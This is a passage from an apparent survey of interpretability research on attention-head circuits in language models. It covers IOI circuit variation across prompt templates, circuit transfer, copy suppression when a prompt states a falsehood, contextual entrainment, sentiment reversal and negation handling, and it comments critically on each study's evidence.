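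This fits what the induction heads do. At the second "John", they attend to the token that followed the first "John". That token is "and" in "John and Mary went", but "went" in "Mary and John went". Later heads could use this difference to identify which name came first, but only in sentences that join the names in the usual way. It is therefore fair to describe the induction heads as passing on the position of the repeated name in the standard prompts, but this description may not fit a sentence with "alongside".

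### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every prompt, because a circuit averaged over many prompts can't show whether the prompts differ. They use ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication) to look for what caused a head to attend where it did.

Take a head that attends from position $d$ to position $s$. Leaving aside biases and position encodings, its attention score before the softmax is $x_d^{\top}\Omega x_s$, where $\Omega=W_QW_K^{\top}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ on the query side and $v_k$ on the key side, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. Since the residual stream $x_d$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs $o_i$, the score splits into one term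 for every combination of component and direction:

$$x_d^{\top}\Omega\,x_s=\sum_i\sum_k\,(o_i^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

Each term corresponds to a candidate "signal", which is what one earlier component writes along one direction that this head reads. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the cause of the attention. The same procedure finds signals on the key side.

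Franco and colleagues build a whole circuit by starting from the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and working backwards, repeating the search for each head they reach. This takes one forward pass and no second prompt. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the average trace has 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for their previous method. Each node is a component at a particular token, so one head can appear several times.

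The method's threshold comes from a rule of thumb, and its trace stops at MLP blocks, without showing what caused a block to write its signal. The method also explains only why heads attend where they do, so it could miss a change in what a head copies.

### Name order and prompt families

Researchers label the two name orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B the subject. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is ABBA, and the version that begins "When John and Mary" is BABA. Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts from 15 sentence templates in both orders and traced those that each model answered correctly. They grouped the prompts by how many signals their circuits shared.

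In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the prompts formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither order nor wording divided the prompts cleanly. All three models have prompt families, but little can be inferred about the families in one model from those in another.

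The GPT-2 split involves the name mover L9H9, one of the best-known IOI heads. This head attends to the indirect object in both orders, but different signals make it do so. The cosine similarity between the combined signals for the two orders is negative on the query side and near zero on the key side. Other parts of the circuit hardly change. The induction head L5H9, for example, receives almost identical signals in both orders, so it is stable at least by this measure. In some cases, a similar signal goes to a different head in each order. For example, L3H2 in the BABA circuit receives nearly the same input as L4H7 in the ABBA circuit.

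Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals in words. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 attends to it because of that mark. In an ABBA sentence the indirect object is the first item, so L9H9 can't use that mark and relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative. They were tested on whether they matched text with a strong signal better than random text, and 63% passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

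The comparison of L9H9 also uses one representative prompt per group: "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". These prompts differ in their names, wording and number of sentences as well as in name order. The clean split across the full set makes it likely that order is responsible, but comparing prompts that differ only in order would give stronger evidence about this head.

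Some of the variation in Pythia is fairly trivial. The representative circuits for "were working at the" and "were commuting to the" use mostly the same heads with the same signals. One difference is that L4H5 also acts at the final "to" in the commuting version, possibly because that sentence contains "to" twice. Gemma's differences look deeper. Between two similar templates, L5H0 receives almost the same signals, but L1H4 and L8H1 receive nearly unrelated ones even though they appear in both circuits.

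### Why shared heads can hide a change

Suppose heads A and B both feed head C under two templates. B writes along the same direction under both templates, but A writes along a different direction under each. The two circuits share all three heads and both connections, so their node overlap and edge overlap are 100%. Only one of the three distinct signals, B's, occurs under both templates, so the signal overlap is 33%.

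Franco and colleagues found this pattern in real circuits. The same prompts separated more clearly by template when the team compared edges instead of nodes, and most clearly when it compared signals. This can also reconcile the 2024 result with the later ones. All 26 heads may take part in every variant of IOI that Nainani's team tried, but a list of heads doesn't show what each head receives.

Franco and colleagues tested the effect of translation by running IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on the multilingual model mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in every language. The signals grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits rose with their grammatical distance (a correlation of 0.83) and with their distance in the language family tree (0.88). These correlations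 are weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs, although the correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B.

### Running one variant's circuit on another

Overlap measures how similar two circuits look. A more direct test is to check whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt still works on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box.

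They wrote 32 variants of these tasks and used EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, to find a circuit for each from 600 prompts. Each circuit kept the top 5% of the model's edges. They scored it by its faithfulness,

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component set to its activation on an altered prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Scores can exceed 1, or fall below 0.

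For each pair of variants, Rai and colleagues tested whether the circuit found on one also worked on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit did worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than random variation between test sets could explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. A one-way transfer may mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more.

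All 9 sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs did, and 4 transferred in neither. Three of those four came from replacing names like "Mary" with labels like "Person X", once in each of the three models.

| Model | Names circuit on labels (labels' own circuit) | Labels circuit on names (names' own circuit) | Jaccard overlap of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
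| GPT-2 small | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) | 0.39 |

The label prompts change more than the vocabulary. They end in "Person" instead of "to", and "Person" has already occurred three times, followed twice by the wrong letter. An ordinary induction head would tend to promote that letter, a problem the name prompts don't pose.

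A borrowed circuit could count as a failure and still score close to the prompts' own circuit. In Llama, a circuit from IOI prompts with three people scored 0.91 on prompts with an added sentence, where the prompts' own circuit scored 0.98. This counts as a failure because the gap exceeds the estimated noise of 0.047. Failures in entity binding could be severe. When the question was about the last of eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for that position scored 0.93, while the circuit for the first box scored 0.27.

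The added-sentence variant repeats the indirect object, as DoubleIO does, so it partly repeats the 2024 test with an automatic method. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary IOI circuit scored 0.61 on the variant's prompts, slightly above the 0.56 scored by the variant's own circuit. The variant's circuit did not transfer to ordinary IOI prompts, where it scored 0.55 against the ordinary circuit's 0.73. These results support the view that the ordinary circuit carries over to prompts with repeated names, but not that the two variants have equivalent circuits.

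Name order gave a similar one-way result in GPT-2 small. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scored 0.55, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scored 0.52, far below the BABA circuit's 0.85. This doesn't necessarily contradict the clean split that Franco and colleagues found, because a BABA circuit can keep working on ABBA prompts even if its edges carry different signals there.

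Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so most of the apparent difference between variants would appear even if the prompts' form stayed the same. Two random sets of edges would overlap by 0.026.

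A circuit can score highly on a set of prompts even when those prompts use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI and sequence-completion prompts in equal parts and used EAP-IG to find a single circuit for the mixture. In GPT-2 small, this circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, although the circuit for sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges came from the circuits found for each task separately. Averaging over many IOI templates could likewise produce a circuit that combines several mechanisms.

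The proposed remedy is to cluster prompts by edge scores before looking for circuits. Clustering separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts.

### Subject-verb agreement

Most of this evidence about templates comes from IOI, whose prompts are rather artificial. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also studied subject-verb agreement, where "The book on the table" should be followed by a singular verb and "The books on the table" by a plural one.

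They first had to rule out noise in the search for circuits, since EAP-IG can return a different circuit when a researcher draws new prompts from the same template. Their method, CEAP, changes how the gradients are weighted. Where EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in an activation $a$, CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step between the two prompts by the change during that step:

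$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the output measure, and $x^0,\dots,x^K$ are evenly spaced blends of the two prompts. If an activation barely changes until the last step, only the gradient at that step should count, as it does under CEAP. In tests with four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits agreed with one another about as well as EAP-IG's did, and often better.

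Wu and colleagues then traced a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks, IOI and naming a later year, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

This edge overlap is much lower than the 0.30 to 0.86 that Rai and colleagues found between variants of IOI. They averaged their circuits over hundreds of prompts, which may have favoured edges that every prompt uses, and the tasks and circuit sizes also differed. An edge overlap near zero also does not mean that the two groups use different heads, because separate sets of connections can run between the same heads.

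Wu and colleagues argue that, because people can express a task in endlessly many templates, a complete circuit for it may be impossible to find, and changing a known circuit may not control the model on new wording. In one of their examples, they found a circuit on one sentence and patched it to encourage plural verbs, but the patch encouraged singular verbs in another sentence.

The example is a good reason to test interventions on new templates. The argument about completeness is weaker, because an unlimited number of templates could share a limited number of circuits. The tested agreement templates fell into just two groups, and a researcher could describe two circuits. Nobody has measured how fast the number of groups grows as templates become more varied.

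They also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero and whose circuits tend to be smaller, use the same circuit for every template. Circuit overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the templates may just have been sharing parts that serve several unrelated tasks.

### Stable circuits and generalisation

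If a model handles each form of a task with different machinery, it might also fail on forms that it has rarely seen. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measurement. Instead of deciding which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gives every edge $e$ a score for how much its removal changes a performance measure $L$ on a subtask $s$:

$$c_s(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big]$$

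where $M_{\setminus e}$ is the model without that edge. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their edge scores. A model's circuit is stable on a task if the average correlation across its subtasks is high, and stays high under each way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, with 64 subtasks, one for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, including one for sums with the longer number first and another for sums with the longer number second. At a threshold of 0.4, they all formed one family, so the subtasks share some mechanisms and differ by degree.

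Accuracy partly followed these families. When adding a six-digit and a two-digit number, the model got 70% of sums right if the six-digit number came first, but 47% if the two-digit number came first. Someone who understands that order doesn't matter in addition would do equally well on both. Accuracy also dropped from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% for a six-digit and a seven-digit number, which belong to different families.

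Circuit stability doesn't match accuracy closely enough to predict it reliably. Accuracy on sums of an eight-digit and a three-digit number was almost the same in either order (34% and 33%), although the two orders belong to different families. It is also unclear whether different edge scores cause poor performance or result from it, because the scores describe a failing computation on sums that the model mostly gets wrong.

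Sun also reports more stable circuits when Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B reason step by step about sports questions. That experiment split the questions at random, so it shows how much the measured circuit varies between samples of the same task, but it doesn't test whether the circuit stays similar when the form of the questions changes.

A low stability score is a warning sign only when the change in wording should leave the computation the same. Sun tested a small model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions with and without parentheses. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the answer. Phi-1.5 still used measurably different circuits for the two versions, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can matter: "not False and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true.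 Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its accuracy changed much less.

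## What happens when a fact is replaced or a replacement word is required

The substitutions described so far changed a prompt's wording but not the rule for answering it. Researchers can also replace a fact with a falsehood, or ask for the opposite of a word in the prompt. The model then either repeats something from the prompt or produces a different word, and each head's contribution shows which of these outputs it makes more likely.

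### Stated falsehoods and remembered facts

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from its training. It favored the copied word in 96% of cases. Because the prompt says "Redefine", "Google" is arguably the right answer, so the experiment measures whether the model relies on the prompt or its training, not its accuracy.

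Ortu and colleagues scored each head using direct logit attribution at the last token, taking its contribution to the logit of "Google" minus its contribution to the logit of "Apple". A positive score means the head favours the stated falsehood, and a negative score means it favours the fact. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 had large positive scores. L10H7 and L11H10 had large negative scores and together made up about 70% of all the negative contributions in the model. All six heads belong to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, as three name movers, a backup name mover and the two negative name movers.

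All six heads attend mainly to "Google", including the two that favour the fact. Those two contribute less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers. Their scores are negative because they lower the logit of "Google", L10H7 by 1.13 and L11H10 by 1.05.

Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the two heads' attention to "Google" by 5, the share rose from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

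Changing two or three numbers has a striking effect, but the multiplication happens after the softmax. An attention weight of 0.4 becomes 2, which the head could never produce by itself, so the experiment shows what the heads can do when amplified. Removal better shows what they normally do, although there were so few factual answers to begin with that it could not have lowered their share by much.

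### Re-examining the fact-favouring heads

Three teams with one member in common, Maria Heuss, repeated these experiments in 2025. All three confirmed that a few heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small largely determine which of the two answers the model gives.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a mistake in the data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts the model answers correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main result held on properly filtered prompts, where the share of factual answers still rose from 5% to 46%.

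In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a control that the original study lacked. They boosted random heads in the same layers, and the model mostly kept repeating the falsehood. When they replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "Pretend the following is true", the important heads in GPT-2 small still supported the same answers.

The idea that the fact-favouring heads specifically oppose falsehoods did not hold up when Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence of the prompt, for example that Apple developed the iPhone. If the heads opposed only falsehoods, boosting them should not have made true answers less frequent. But GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with a multiplier of 5 and less than 70% with a multiplier of 10. This fits the general copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues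 found in L10H7.

Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, instead describe the heads as "copy regulators" that penalise copying falsehoods and reward copying facts. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in true answers that Campregher and colleagues measured, at least when the heads are boosted.

If the heads only suppress "Google", the extra factual answers must come from somewhere else, and often they come from the prompt. The subject contains the answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, as in "Honda Aviator". With a multiplier of 10, Campregher and colleagues got the factual answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, the model gave neither the fact nor the falsehood.

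Dotsinski and colleagues found something similar when they turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows the percentage of all prompts for which GPT-2 small gave each answer, before and after the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention by 5.

| Second sentence | Heads | Fact | Falsehood | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first | normal | 5% | 95% | 0% |
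| Repeats the first | boosted | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Asks a question | normal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Asks a question | boosted | 64% | 4% | 32% |

With the question, boosting the heads removed almost all the falsehoods, but most were replaced by answers that were neither the fact nor the falsehood. Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% factual answers in this condition because they leave out these cases. The table shows that asking a question increased factual answers about as much as boosting the heads did. GPT-2 small seems to copy "Google" largely because the second sentence repeats the first sentence word for word.

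The method worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that clearly favoured the falsehood. Switching it off had only a mild effect, as did boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, and the share of factual answers rose from 15% to 22%. Perhaps the behaviour depends on more heads in this model, or direct attribution missed important heads that act only indirectly.

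### The kind of answer matters

Campregher and colleagues then sorted the prompts by whether the answer was a place, a language, an organisation or something else. In GPT-2 small, the answer's category affected how strongly the main heads contributed but not which answer they supported. The subject's category mattered much less.

Pythia-6.9B varied more. Two of its heads, L18H10 and L24H5, favoured the falsehood in some categories and the fact in others. Their average scores over all prompts were 0.00 and 0.03, so a researcher looking only at averages would have ignored them. But L24H5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.78, so it often had a sizeable effect on individual prompts.

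L20H18, one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted in this model, contributed mainly when the answer was not an organisation. Its value-output matrix fits this pattern, because the words it writes most strongly relate to places and languages. The evidence from weights and from prompts agrees, which makes it more likely that the head specialises.

Other experiments also suggest that labels based on averages are fragile. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) found that "context heads" and "memory heads" can switch roles when the conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge becomes slightly stronger or weaker. A head that switches roles may still be following the same rule.

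### Contextual entrainment

A prompt can pull a model away from the right answer even when it contains nothing false. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models give a higher score to almost any word that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they named contextual entrainment. Putting "Asia." before "Greece is located on the continent of" distracted Llama-3.1-8B. Even a random word like "Promotion" became more likely as an answer. Such increases could be 10-fold to 100-fold, though usually from a tiny starting probability.

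Induction heads can't fully explain this effect, because a single random word at the start of a prompt has no preceding token that could recur. The effect also depends partly on meaning, since false statements distracted the models more than true ones did.

Niu and colleagues found that 3% to 10% of a model's heads were involved in the effect of the distracting text, depending on the setting. When they set these heads' outputs to zero, the model answered much as it would have without that text. They found different heads for different kinds of fact, so they concluded that the heads were largely specific to each relation, such as "capital of".

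Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that conclusion by using the heads found for one relation on another. Their prompts put a true but irrelevant fact first, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They used 19 relations in four families, including parts and wholes (a wheel and a car) and categories (a sparrow and a bird).

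The margin $M$ is the logit of the right answer, "Beijing", minus that of the distractor, "Tokyo". If $S$ is a set of heads and $M_S$ the margin after zeroing them, the recovery is

$$R_S=\frac{M_S(x_{\text{attack}})-M(x_{\text{attack}})}{M(x_{\text{clean}})-M(x_{\text{attack}})}$$

where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt without the first sentence and $x_{\text{attack}}$ the prompt with it. Suppose the first sentence lowers the margin from 5 to 1, and zeroing the heads brings it back to 4. The recovery is then 3/4. Zheng and Shi kept only the prompts where the model originally preferred the right answer and the distractor lowered the margin by at least 0.5, which left 1,722 of 2,280.

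To find the heads, they gave each attention head an adjustable switch and used gradient descent to learn which ones to turn off, with a penalty for turning off too many. They then zeroed the 80 highest-ranked of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Where the 80 heads came from | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| A search on all relations together | 1.46 |
| A search on the tested relation | 1.40 |
| A search on another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
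| A search on a relation in a different family | 0.84 |
| Heads that few of the single-relation searches found | 0.08 |
| Random heads | −0.09 |

Heads found for a relation in a different family still undid 84% of the damage on average. If each relation had its own mechanism, this figure should have been close to zero. Heads found by searching on the tested relation did considerably better, so the relation does matter. The evidence that the family matters is weaker, with an estimated advantage of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.236).

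Zheng and Shi explain the pattern with a common core of heads that appears in many searches, plus smaller groups specific to a family or a relation. They point out that 75 of the 80 heads from the search on all relations also appeared in at least one single-relation search, but 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of those 80. The average overlap is better evidence, because a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the all-relations set, while two random sets would share about 6.

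The heads that the single-relation searches found most often also accounted for most of the effect. Zheng and Shi ranked heads only by how many searches had found them, and zeroing the top 80 gave a recovery of 1.35. The effect depends on a fairly large number of heads, though, since zeroing only the top 20 from the all-relations search gave a recovery of 0.21.

A recovery above 1 means the margin was higher than it had been without the distractor, so zeroing the heads must do more than cancel the distraction. Zeroing them also appears to raise the margin by about 1 on clean prompts, which would account for most of the excess. Zheng and Shi therefore tried a gentler intervention on 100 prompts, replacing the heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on the clean prompt. Recovery was 0.60 for the core, compared with 0.07 for the rarely found heads.

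Zeroing the core did little harm to the recall of ordinary facts. Without a distractor, the right answer was among the model's top three 82.9% of the time normally and 84.1% with the core removed. Removing the heads found for a single relation lowered the figure to 78.5% on average, and to 72.3% for the country-capital heads. A search on one relation probably also picks up heads that the model needs to recall that relation. Removing the core did lower accuracy on a set of tasks where the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, with top-ten accuracy falling from 66.9% to 61.0%.

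Zheng and Shi found a similar core in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But their prompts separate entrainment from ordinary induction less well than a random word does. In the example, "is" comes right before "Tokyo" and again right before the answer, so an induction head would also promote "Tokyo". The core may therefore include induction heads, and it is unknown whether the same heads are responsible when the distractor is a single unrelated word.

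### Reversing a sentiment

In other tasks, the model has to use a word from the prompt to find a different one. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied prompts like "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". The model should change "good" to a negative word such as "bad" and keep the rest of the sentence the same. The logit difference is the score of "bad" minus the score of "good".

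Nguyen and colleagues traced the circuit in GPT-2 small with transcoders, which are substitutes for MLP blocks with units that are easier to interpret. It works roughly as follows:

1. At "Negative", the first MLP block writes a signal for negative sentiment into the residual stream.
2. At the final "is", L7H5 attends mostly to "Negative" and copies the signal there.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 8 and 9 use the signal to raise the score of "bad" relative to "good".
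4. L9H7 and L10H7 attend to "good" and also shift the balance towards "bad".

Two other heads, L10H1 and L10H4, also attend to "good", but they work against this circuit by making the model more likely to repeat it. An attention map alone would not distinguish L10H1 from L9H7, although the two heads have opposite effects on the answer. L10H7 contributes most on prompts where the model ranks "good" above the correct answer, which is consistent with its copy suppression.

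The signs of these contributions depend on which answer is correct. If the prompt ends in "is not", the correct answer is "good", and most of the heads' contributions change sign. L10H1 still promotes "good", which now helps.

To test the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied L7H5's value vector at "Negative" by powers of two, up to 1,024. They separately multiplied L10H1's value vector at "good" by negative numbers, which makes the head suppress "good" instead of promoting it. Each change made the model prefer the negative word more often. Combining them worked no better than amplifying L7H5 alone, apparently because the amplified signal also alters the computations in later layers, including layer 10.

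GPT-2 small was then asked to rewrite whole sentences from film reviews. Because the sentiment word can be anywhere in such a sentence, L10H1 could not be targeted, and only L7H5 was amplified. The flip rate, the share of rewritten sentences that a classifier assigned to the opposite sentiment, rose from under 50% to over 90%. The number of word changes relative to the original sentence differed by less than 10% from the unmodified model's.

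This is good evidence that L7H5 can control the output's sentiment, but weaker evidence that the rewrites were good, because the classifier and the count of changed words don't measure whether a sentence is fluent or makes sense. Large multipliers also push the head far outside its normal range.

Amplifying L13H10, which carries the label's signal in Pythia-410M, gave similar results. Attention heads seem to contribute more to changing the sentiment in both Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, where the MLP blocks produce much of the change.

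## How heads handle negation

Adding "not" to a prompt changes which answers are right without naming any of them. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely, and the model can add up their effects. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation* that this doesn't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Amphibian" makes "frog" more likely, and "not" favours no particular animal because it can come before anything. The model has to combine the two words before it can answer "dog".

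Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model might handle a negation such as "not an amphibian". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animal words in general and lowers those of amphibian words. Copy-suppressing heads such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small do something similar. Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a vector that represents "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of words like "mammal" and "dog".

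Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so lowering the logit of every amphibian word by 2 gives exactly the same probabilities as raising the logit of every other word by 2. Researchers therefore can't tell from the final answer which of these happened and have to look at the heads' outputs.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, for 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a word like "indeed" ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a") and the other contains a negation such as "not". Each prompt has one right answer, such as "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second. The team tested six base models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters each and no extra training to follow instructions.

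Let $\Delta(P)$ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" on prompt $P$. The model is right on the negated prompt $P_-$ if $\Delta(P_-)>0$. It is *sensitive* to the negation if

$$\Delta(P_-)>\Delta(P_+)$$

where $P_+$ is the positive prompt. Suppose $\Delta$ is −5 with "indeed" and −1 with "not". The model still ranks "frog" above "dog" and gets the negated prompt wrong, but "not" has moved it in the right direction.

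| Model | Right on positive prompts | Right on negated prompts | Sensitive | Right on negated prompts, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

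An accuracy near 50% is close to chance, but it means that negation changes the model's choice in about half of the cases. A model that ignored "not" completely would keep choosing "frog" and score only about 5% on the negated prompts. The result doesn't depend much on the pair of answers used. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits over several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts was still only 53% to 64%.

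However, a model would pass the sensitivity test even if "not" merely weakened the link between "amphibian" and "frog", without the model working out which animals aren't amphibians. The high scores show that "not" has an effect in the right direction, but not what computation produces it.

### Shortcut heads

Zhou and colleagues switched off attention to find out why the models so often answer wrongly. Their method, attention-sink ablation, lets a head attend only to the first token and the current one. This puts the head in the state typical of inactive heads, which tend to attend to the nearly contentless first token. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token, 0.1 on the current token and 0.3 on "amphibian", the ablation changes these weights to about 0.86, 0.14 and 0.

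The head can then no longer bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt, but it still produces a fairly normal kind of output, which zero ablation doesn't guarantee. In these six models, the last token already gives those two positions 64% to 80% of its attention on average.

Zhou and colleagues applied the ablation to every layer from a given starting layer onwards, trying each possible starting layer. The last column of the table gives the best result for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B, this came from switching off attention from layer 17 of 32 onwards, and in all six models the best starting layer was in the second half. By that point, accuracy on the positive prompts had almost reached its normal level, so the later attention layers contributed little to those prompts but considerably hurt performance on the negated ones.

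Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to *shortcut heads*, which promote words associated with a concept whether or not it is negated, leading to errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The gains from removing late attention are probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the best starting layer on the same prompts they used to report the results. The ablation also switches off every head in a layer at once, so it locates the shortcut in certain layers without identifying individual heads. The model still gets about a third of the negated prompts wrong without late attention, so the shortcut can't be the only problem.

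OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and later recovered to its final level. This would be expected if the model first learned a shortcut, associating "frog" with "amphibian", and only later learned how "not" changes the sentence. But accuracy measures only the model's answers, so it doesn't show when any particular head formed.

### Evidence for construction

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the part of the computation that handles negation correctly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They describe it in four steps.

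Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect whether the prompt was negated from the residual stream at the last token of "amphibian", with nearly perfect accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because any head that records the immediately preceding words would make the negated and non-negated prompts distinguishable, even if later layers don't use the difference.

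Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues switched off attention at the last token in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama, this sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts when done around layer 14, raised it around layer 17, and hardly changed it in much later layers. The shortcut therefore acts only a few layers after the mechanism it overrides. Replacing the attention outputs with those from the positive prompts also pointed to the middle layers, and results in Mistral were similar.

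In the step that bears most directly on the two hypotheses, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the attention output at the last token in layers 10 to 18 by the unembedding matrix, as in direct logit attribution, to see which words it promoted. For "not a gas" the promoted words included "solid", for "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not near the ocean" they included "inland". A language model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the ten most promoted words in each layer and found at least one related to "not Y" in over 80% of the examples. In over 30% of examples, it found some words related to Y itself among those the output suppressed most, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14.

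Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do both, and that construction plays the larger part. The examples make it hard to deny that construction happens, but the comparison between 80% and 30% is less convincing:

- The annotator had up to 90 promoted words per example (ten in each of nine layers) in which to find a single match.
- Far more words fit "not Y" than fit Y. The annotator could count anything logically incompatible with Y, and the worked example in its instructions accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable".
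- Both figures count how often a related word turns up. They don't measure how much the promotion or the suppression changes the answer.

A natural control would be to give the annotator the outputs from the "indeed" prompts and see how often it still finds words related to "not Y".

Finally, MLP blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the constructed representation into a specific answer. Zhou and colleagues split the outputs of these blocks with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a small number of more interpretable "latents". On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe". Such clear cases were rare. The researchers inspected about 50 latents for each of about 20 examples and found 13 interpretable latents that promoted the right kind of answer, all from just 8 of the examples.

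### Questions with one answer to avoid

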